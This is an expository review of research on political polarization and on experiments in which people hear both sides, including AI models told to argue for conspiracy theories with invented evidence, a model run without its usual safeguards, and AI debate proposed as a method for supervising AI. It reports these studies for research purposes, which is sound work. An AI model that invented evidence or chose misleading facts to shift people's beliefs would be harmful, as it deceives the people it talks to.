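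*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is a written discussion of the book. In it, the political scientist John Sides pointed out that two parties can move in the same direction and still end up further apart if one moves more. Another participant, Andrew Little, said that in his models of motivated reasoning, where people want to reach a particular conclusion, the motive often weakens the effect of information, while backlash is hard to predict. If the motive mainly weakens the effect of unwelcome information, the result is the last row of the table. Coppock's evidence against backfire therefore cannot rule out motivated reasoning, though similar effects across parties suggest that it is seldom strong.

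### Biased assimilation

People tend to judge evidence that agrees with them as better than evidence that does not, which is called biased assimilation. The best-known evidence for this is a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which students read one report on each side of whether the death penalty deters crime. If people also give more weight to evidence that agrees with them, messages that support their views will have larger effects than messages that oppose them.

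*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) reproduces the 1979 study's results after each report. After the first report, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence, but supporters moved further when it favoured deterrence and opponents moved further when it did not. By the end, the groups were further apart. The only sign of backfire was that supporters who read the unfavourable report second became slightly more convinced of deterrence. The 1979 paper gave no measure of variation, so this may have been chance.

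Later studies of mixed evidence, which Jern and colleagues also review, had less consistent results:

- McHoskey (1995) gave people arguments for the official account of the Kennedy assassination and for a conspiracy. Those with strong prior beliefs diverged, and those with weak ones did not.
- Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009) found the same difference between strong and weak prior beliefs across eight political issues.
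- Liberman and Chaiken (1992) gave people one report that linked coffee to a disease and one that did not. People who did not drink coffee came to believe more in the link, while heavy drinkers did not change their minds.
- Munro and Ditto (1997) gave people conflicting studies of stereotypes about gay people. Their beliefs about the stereotypes did not diverge, but their general attitudes towards gay people did.

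Coppock objects to how the 1979 study measured change. The students reported their own change in belief on a scale from −8 to +8, so they had to remember what they used to think and judge how much it had changed. A committed supporter who has just spent half an hour on the subject might report becoming "more in favour" to express how strongly she feels, even if she would rate her belief the same as before. Taking ratings before and after, with a control group, is safer.

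Guess and Coppock did both. Some of their participants received one message from each side, while others received neutral messages. The table shows how far the two-sided group ended up from the neutral group, calculated from their regression results, which adjust for people's initial views. "Supporters" and "opponents" are people who initially supported or opposed the death penalty or a higher minimum wage.

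| What participants rated | Effect on supporters | Effect on opponents | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.49 | +$0.60 | −$0.11 |
| Raising the minimum wage (1 to 7) | −0.07 | −0.34 | +0.27 |
| The death penalty (1 to 7) | +0.19 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| Belief that executions deter crime (1 to 7) | +0.28 | +0.30 | −0.02 |

None of the four changes in the gap is distinguishable from zero. The last row is the closest counterpart to the 1979 study, where opponents reported believing less in deterrence after reading both reports. Here they believed in it slightly more, by the same amount as supporters. The comparison reports probably explain the rise, because they were meant to be inconclusive but left average belief at 3.13, about as low as the 3.27 among people who read two reports that denied deterrence.

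The samples in these comparisons were small. Only 93 people watched the neutral videos about the minimum wage, so the gap in support for an increase could plausibly have shrunk by as much as 0.3 steps or grown by as much as 0.9. The results are good evidence against the dramatic polarization reported in 1979, but they don't rule out modest polarization.

The other prominent study, by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006), has a different weakness. Their students rated arguments about gun control and affirmative action, preferred those they agreed with, and spent longer arguing against the rest. Coppock accepts these findings but rejects the claim that balanced information made the students more extreme. In that part of the study, the students chose what to read from labelled sources such as the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns, and mostly picked their own side. Even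 if every student had moved toward what they read, the two groups would still have moved further apart.

Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) assigned the amount of unwelcome information at random. Small amounts had no clear effect, and larger amounts moved people's views towards it. In paired AI advocacy, a listener who has to hear both advocates cannot select her evidence unless she can choose whom to question or for how long.

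### Competing frames

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman study competition between frames, which are messages that draw attention to different sides of an issue. For example, a message about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks, might emphasise terrorism or civil liberties. In experiments they published in 2010, opposing messages received at the same time neutralised each other. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the first had faded. People who thought more carefully about the messages held on to the earlier one.

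If two advocates are equally persuasive, the one who speaks later could have more influence. Coppock estimates that a third to a half of a typical persuasive effect remains after ten days. If each advocate moved listeners by 4 points and the second spoke ten days after the first, the first would have 1.3 to 2 points left right after the second spoke, and the second would be ahead by 2 to 2.7. This would shift supporters and opponents in the same direction, so it would not polarize them unless the two groups heard the advocates in different orders.

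Messages that cancel out on average may still polarise people. In the invented example, the two listeners average 50 points whether they end at 68 and 32, at 70 and 30, or at 72 and 28. Cancellation in the sense used here requires evidence that the gap between the two sides did not change. Coppock reanalysed and repeated the Patriot Act experiment, and reports no backlash in any of his experiments. That supports the claim that the frames moved people in the intended directions, but it does not show that supporters and opponents moved equally.

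Outside experiments, messages also compete with party loyalty and everything else people read. In the discussion of Coppock's book, Sides said that survey experiments force people to consume the information, whereas trends in actual public opinion are often not parallel. Druckman added that, in his own research, corrections of misperceptions had not held up against competing information.

### When polarization is rational

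Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how a rational person should revise a belief. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Two people who agree on that ratio must revise their beliefs in the same direction, however much they disagreed beforehand. Psychologists had therefore often treated the 1979 result as proof of irrationality.

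Jern and colleagues showed that this conclusion does not follow if the evidence also depends on something else about which the two people disagree, such as whether to trust the experts. In one of their models, researchers tend to find what experts in their field already believe. The chance that a study supports deterrence is:

- 90% if deterrence is real and most experts believe in it
- 50% if deterrence is real and most experts doubt it
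- 50% if deterrence is not real and most experts believe in it
- 10% if deterrence is not real and most experts doubt it

Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob is 20% sure that it deters crime and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. They both read a study that supports deterrence, then one that contradicts it. This sequence has a 25% chance of occurring if the experts are wrong (0.5 × 0.5) but only a 9% chance if they are right (0.9 × 0.1), so both Alice and Bob become more suspicious of the experts. Alice thinks that if the experts are wrong, they most likely doubt a real effect, so her belief in deterrence rises to 88%. Bob thinks that if they are wrong, they most likely believe in an effect that does not exist, so his belief falls to 12%.

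Jern and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation of the 1979 study, since nobody asked the students what they thought about experts. Coppock objects that Bayesian explanations in general are too flexible. Almost any change of belief fits some assumption about the likelihood ratio, so a good fit to one study is weak support for an explanation.

A better test fixes the assumptions in advance. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues in which 314 people diagnosed a fictional patient from two conflicting test results. The researchers controlled how common each disease was and how often the test erred. For one combination of results, a perfect Bayesian who began 65% sure of a type of disease should have ended 83% sure.

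Among people who saw that combination, 44.8% became more confident in their initial view, compared with 30.5% of a control group whose results should not have changed anyone's mind. But on average their confidence rose no more than the control group's. Where Bayes' rule called for less confidence, people did become much less sure. A second experiment with 1,206 people showed the same pattern. In some versions, one diagnosis would raise the participant's taxes, but this made no significant difference to how people revised their beliefs. People seem to follow Bayes' rule better when it calls for less confidence, which would favour convergence. However, this may not carry over to politics, because an invented disease provokes much less loyalty than a political party does.

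The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a deeper objection in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. He notes that an ordinary Bayesian cannot predict which way her own beliefs will move, because if she could, she should already have moved them. According to *Rational Polarization*, this holds however people distribute their trust. Alice's beliefs follow this principle. Two studies in favour of deterrence would have taken her to 96% and two against it to 54%, and the average over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is the 80% she started with. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only under a theory that gives up this principle.

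The objection matters more for paired AI advocacy than for the 1979 study. Alice learned something from the disagreement between the studies because they could have agreed. A listener who knows that two AIs were instructed to argue opposite sides expects them to disagree, so she learns nothing from the disagreement about whom to trust. Alice should therefore stay at 80% there unless the content of the arguments surprises her. This is an inference from the model, and no experiment has compared declared advocates with independent sources that happen to conflict. Listeners could still polarize if they discounted the AI that opposed their view.

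### Why separate effects may not add up

One-sided experiments measure friendly and opposing effects separately. If these effects can be put straight into the formula, it predicts convergence in the election experiments, where preferences moved mainly among people whom the AI opposed. It also predicts convergence in Guess and Coppock's gun control experiment. Friendly evidence raised support for stricter laws by 1 percentage point among supporters and lowered it by 3 among opponents. Opposing evidence lowered support by 7 points among supporters and raised it by 2 among opponents. The formula predicts that hearing both would narrow the gap between the groups by 5 points.

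Some of that convergence may be an artefact of the scale. About 93% of the supporters who saw no evidence already wanted stricter laws, so friendly evidence could hardly raise the figure. Under Bayes' rule, a probability above 50% likewise rises less than it falls in response to equally strong evidence. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a claim and hears two opposing arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of its own side. The friendly argument alone would take her to about 78%, a rise of 8 points, and the opposing one alone would take her to about 61%, a fall of 9. Adding the unrounded effects predicts that she will end just under 69%, but the arguments cancel exactly and leave her at 70%.

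Alice's case has the opposite problem. A single supporting study would raise her belief from 80% to 93%, and a single opposing one would lower it to 67%. The two effects are equal in size, so the formula predicts that she stays at 80% after reading both, but she ends at 88%. Two advocates might also answer each other's points, which no one-sided experiment can measure. The separate effects give a reasonable first guess at the combined effect, but the only direct test is an experiment in which the same people hear both sides.

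## Experiments in which people hear both sides

Few experiments let the same person hear both sides, and most of them were designed to study something other than backlash. The closest to having AIs argue both sides is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which one AI argued that a conspiracy theory was true and a second AI then rebutted what the first had said.

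The debunking dialogues recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory, so an AI arguing for the theory would have had little room to increase their belief. The four new experiments recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure. Each participant named a conspiracy theory, explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it, and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

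### An AI for the theory and an AI against it

The first experiment used a model without the usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Among 1,092 people, who started at about 55 points on average, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory (interval 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against (interval 10.1 to 14.1). The 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. However, the AI arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the AI arguing in favour. The experiment had no comparison group that chatted about something unrelated, but drift should matter little among people who start near the middle of the scale.

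People preferred the AI that argued for the theory. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the opposing AI, and said it gave them more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14). They also found it more collaborative, but rated the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the AI that argued against the theory was challenging their judgment. Trust in AI nevertheless rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 on a seven-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against.

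In the second experiment, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, people showed the same preference on all three ratings. But the paper also reports that, across all four experiments, people rated the AI arguing against more favorably overall, by 0.23 standard deviations. The discussion section repeats only the first finding. The effects on belief are therefore better supported than the claim about which AI people preferred.

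### What happened after the correction

Everyone who had talked to the AI arguing for a theory then went through a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed they understood that they had probably seen false claims. A second AI, given the first AI's instructions and the transcript of the conversation, rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

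If the effects of the two sides simply added up, +13.6 and −12.1 would leave people 1.5 points above their starting level, but they ended about 7 points lower than that. In the second experiment, with 814 people, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. The two effects (+11.9 and −12.9) add up to −1.0, and people ended 3.2 points below their starting level.

The correcting AI had advantages that an advocate in a debate would lack, so these comparisons are not a fair test of addition. The notice had already told people that the first AI had misled them. If the notice alone made them disregard everything the first AI had said, their belief would have returned to about 55, and the second conversation would explain only the last 5.8 points. If the notice had no effect, the second AI must have been far more persuasive than an AI that argued against a theory from the outset, perhaps because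 it knew which claims to attack. The researchers measured belief only after both parts of the correction, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

The correction offers some evidence against backlash, because people who had just learned that one AI had misled them still changed their views a lot in response to another. However, participants answered the questions about trust in AI before the correction, so it is unknown whether learning they had been misled made them warier of chatbots.

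No group heard the two sides in the opposite order. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to the AI arguing against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief remained lower afterward. But that conversation only corrected false claims and did not argue for the theory.

### Allowing only true claims

In the third experiment, which had 818 participants, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against a theory worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Its arguments for a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the effect in the first experiment.

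Part of the loss occurred because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was instructed to, and often presented accurate facts against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory with accurate claims, the effect was roughly 7.6 points, or 64% of the effect in the second experiment.

So an AI that is banned from making false claims can still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims for a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 and 11.5 points.

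The fourth experiment assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. For each model that argued both sides, the table shows the change in belief from each side and the sum of the two, which is the change that simple addition predicts for someone who hears both. The sums are uncertain by several points.

| AI | Argued for | Argued against | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
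| Model without the usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | +1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | −6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | −9.2 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +2.4 |

The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, followed instructions to argue for a conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations and mostly argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among people the model was supposed to persuade. If GPT-5.2 debated itself about a conspiracy theory, both copies would often argue the same side.

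When people hear both sides at once, an opponent can point out invented evidence during the conversation, a protection these experiments did not provide. The sums are therefore better evidence of how strong each side is alone than of how a debate would end.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for the theory, the share of supportive posts rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues infer that debunking may keep its advantage where opposing bots compete. That is plausible, but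 participants only imagined posting, and the experiment did not test bots competing with each other.

### Warning people before they meet a false claim

In the conspiracy experiments, the corrective AI spoke second. Prebunking reverses the order by giving people a weakened version of a false claim, along with the facts against it, before they encounter the full claim.

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers assigned each person one of five election rumours, such as that hackers or faulty voting machines had changed results. Some people read an AI-written article that rebutted the rumour, while a control group read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read a human-written article that argued for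 the rumour.

Belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 out of 10 in the control group, but fell slightly from 4.85 to 4.78 among people who had read the rebuttal first. The early rebuttal cancelled the false article's effect. The researchers did not measure belief between the two articles, so the experiment cannot show how far the rebuttal alone would have moved people or whether the two articles' effects add together.

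Washington University in St. Louis, where one of the researchers works, gives the figures from the published version. The difference was 0.55 points immediately and 0.17 points a week later, when it was still significant. Confidence that votes would be counted accurately nationwide was 0.19 points higher at first, but that gain did not last the week.

The researchers had worried that Republicans might react badly to a rebuttal of election rumours, but they found that it did not raise belief in the rumour among supporters of any party. The 2024 preprint and WashU agree that there was no backfire. The preprint also reports no significant difference in effect between the parties, while WashU reports that belief fell by roughly one point among Republicans and ideological moderates a week later. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.17, unless it measures something other than the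 difference from the control group.

A separate experiment with different participants tested whether a chatbot can do the same. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, and 4,385 of them again the week after the election. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot, and the others read an article. In each format, some people received a rebuttal of rumours about voter fraud or voter rolls, and others material on an unrelated voting topic. Everyone then read two real articles that made the false claims.

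The rebuttals lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points out of 10 immediately and by 0.20 at the second survey. The chatbot and the article worked about equally well, but the article group had only 624 people, too few to reveal a small difference. Belief moved in the intended direction among Democrats, Independents and Republicans straight after the articles.

The rebuttals also lowered belief in rumours from the topic that a participant had not been assigned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Participants had read neither a rebuttal of these rumours nor an article promoting them. The effect may look larger because nobody argued for these rumours afterwards, but the two outcomes cover different claims, so comparing them directly is risky. The result suggests that an AI's warning can make people more doubtful of related claims.

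### Arguing one's own side against an AI

People can also hear both sides by arguing one side themselves while an AI argues the other. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which people debated or discussed politics with an AI. Of the 527 American participants, 469 talked to the AI. Some had to defend their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling while the AI took the other side. Others had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it. A small comparison group wrote an essay alone. Two weeks later, participants repeated the task on a new issue.

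People who defended their own view moved further towards the opposite side than people who argued against theirs (d = 0.20). The gap between how they felt about people who agreed with them and people who disagreed also shrank more (d = 0.21). The researchers had expected the reverse. Classroom research had suggested that playing devil's advocate opens people's minds, while defending their own side entrenches them. With an AI partner, the arguments people heard seem to have mattered more than the ones they made.

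Similarly, among people defending their own view, those who faced an AI changed their views more than those who wrote an essay alone (d = 0.43). Among people arguing against their own view, the AI made no clear difference. The essay groups had only 58 people in total, so these comparisons are imprecise.

The effects on empathy and tolerance were less favourable. People who argued against their own view with an AI reported less understanding of the other side in the moment than people who did so in an essay (d = 0.53). The AI group's general tendency to take other people's points of view rose a little over the next two weeks, but this finding came from an unplanned analysis with 10 people in the essay comparison group. Defending one's own view against an AI also lowered support for democratic norms compared with writing an essay (d = 0.35).

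### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Most experiments with two opposing AIs come from AI safety research and are meant to help people find the right answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which answer is right. The researchers assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

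*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate. Short debates did not make judges more accurate in early experiments, but results improved when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) used this arrangement and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness. Without such private information, debate has not consistently produced more accurate answers than judges give on their own.

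These experiments usually compare hearing both sides with hearing a single AI adviser, which argues for an answer chosen at random and is therefore right about half the time. The single-adviser setup resembles the one-sided dialogues described earlier, except that the person knows the adviser may be defending a wrong answer.

### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked whether debate helps people who hold strong beliefs about the subject. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims true or false, such as that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants then talked either to two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or to one copy that argued a randomly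 chosen side. Both kinds of exchange had three rounds, and participants could ask questions. Afterwards they judged the claim again.

The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after.

| Judges | Two opposing AIs | One AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

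The 15.2% improvement that the abstract describes for people with mainstream views is the gap between their final accuracy after debate (71.1) and after the single adviser (55.9). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and the rest of the gap comes from the single adviser making them less accurate. For sceptics, the final gap was 4.7 points and not significant. The table is based on 448 sessions of each kind, but these came from only 68 people, so the sessions are not all independent evidence.

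Debate helped sceptics and people with mainstream views about equally, by 7 points each. Their confidence also moved towards the correct answer by similar amounts, 14.6 points for sceptics and 15.3 for people with mainstream views. If sceptics had hardened their views when an AI argued for the scientific consensus, they should have gained less.

Confidence also matched accuracy better after debates than after a single adviser. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always claiming to be 50% sure would score 0.25, so people who heard a debate did only slightly better than that, and people who heard one adviser did worse.

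In the study by Rahman and colleagues, when a single AI adviser argued against a person's initial answer, the person adopted the adviser's answer in about 60% of sessions. The rate was 75% when the adviser was right and 51% when it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues write that an adviser who disagreed with people often triggered resistance, but these figures show mostly the opposite. The single adviser did harm mainly because people believed it too readily.

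People abandoned their initial answer in about 14% of the sessions in which the adviser supported it. A few of them may have reacted against the adviser, but some people would change their minds on a second look anyway, and no group judged the claims twice without an AI. People changed their answers in 24% to 28% of sessions with two AIs, compared with 35% to 38% with a single adviser. People with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions with debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

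The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments on claims about climate change and reports a 4% to 10% advantage for debate over a single adviser across the two subjects.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Most people had already heard many arguments about COVID-19, but Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) and supersonic passenger aircraft. For each subject they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed, which makes some of the false statements seem plausible.

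Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a second group, who talked to a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The debate group happened to start well below that, so it was likely to improve somewhat on a second attempt anyway. After the intervention, the two groups differed by about 9 percentage points. The percentages imply only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, so that difference could be due to chance.

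Two other groups in the same study provide some support. Both read the same kind of debate and then discussed the question, one with other people and one with two AIs. After the debate but before the discussion, accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second. Neither change was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, but all three groups that read a debate improved.

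Another group answered questions about an aspect of the subject that had not been debated. They got 58.4% right, which the researchers take as a sign that the effect carried over to related questions. The interval ran from 49% to 67%, so guessing could also explain the result.

People who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Among those who read a debate, either alone or before a discussion with other people, 61% of answers were correct overall, compared with 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher. Confidence ratings can help a supervisor decide which judgments to rely on.

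### Who speaks last

The order in which two advocates speak could bias the listener. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared two debate formats. In the simultaneous format, both AIs write their arguments for a round without seeing what the other has just written. In the sequential format, the second AI reads the first one's argument before replying, so it gets an extra chance to attack, and the first AI cannot answer its last message. The sequential format significantly favoured the second debater.

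The judge in that study was another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result does not show that people would be biased in the same way. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion without a correct answer, and the researchers recorded which side the judge chose. Chong and Druckman found a similar effect in people, most of whom gave more weight to the latest of several political messages, but the first message had had days or weeks to fade. In the experiments with AI, the corrective conversations came last and the prebunking articles came first. Both moved people towards the truth, but none of these experiments varied the order.

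Before the debates in the same study, the researchers asked four models which side of each dilemma they favoured, and kept only the dilemmas on which the answers stayed consistent. A model persuaded the judge more often when it defended the side it had favoured, but another AI that compared the arguments in pairs rated the ones for the other side as better. Two copies of a model might therefore not argue equally well, even with identical instructions. Having the copies swap sides would show whether one position wins regardless of which copy defends it, but not whether the position or the model's leaning is responsible.

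### Judging a claim and changing an attitude

Debate experiments measure accuracy, while the rest of the literature uses ratings. In a debate experiment, a judge chooses which of two statements is true, and the researchers check the choice against a known answer. An attitude such as support for closing a high street to cars has no known answer, so researchers can only record people's views before and after.

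Accuracy can also rise while polarization increases. Suppose 60% of people with mainstream views accept a true claim about vaccines, compared with 40% of sceptics. After a debate, the figures are 85% and 45%. Overall accuracy has risen from 50% to 65%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 to 40 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues found equal gains for sceptics and people with mainstream views, which makes this less likely in their experiment but does not rule it out. Their claims included some that suit each side, and an average across such claims does not show how far apart the groups were on any one of them.

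Debates can push AI judges with opposing beliefs further apart. In part of the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief and then had them judge the debates. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share choosing the true statement rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given the false one. The gap between the two groups widened by about 7 points, while overall accuracy barely changed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 3.5% to 20.2% among judges given the false belief, and the gap narrowed. Neither result predicts how people would react, because a model told to believe something is a poor stand-in for a person who does believe it.

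No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured people's policy attitudes before and after they heard two AI advocates argue opposite sides, although one may exist outside the preprint literature. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) is one of the designs that come close. Participants discuss whether economic growth can help protect the environment with a chatbot that opposes their views, supports them or takes no side, and then talk to another partner. Each participant meets only one of these chatbots, so nobody hears two AIs argue against each other.
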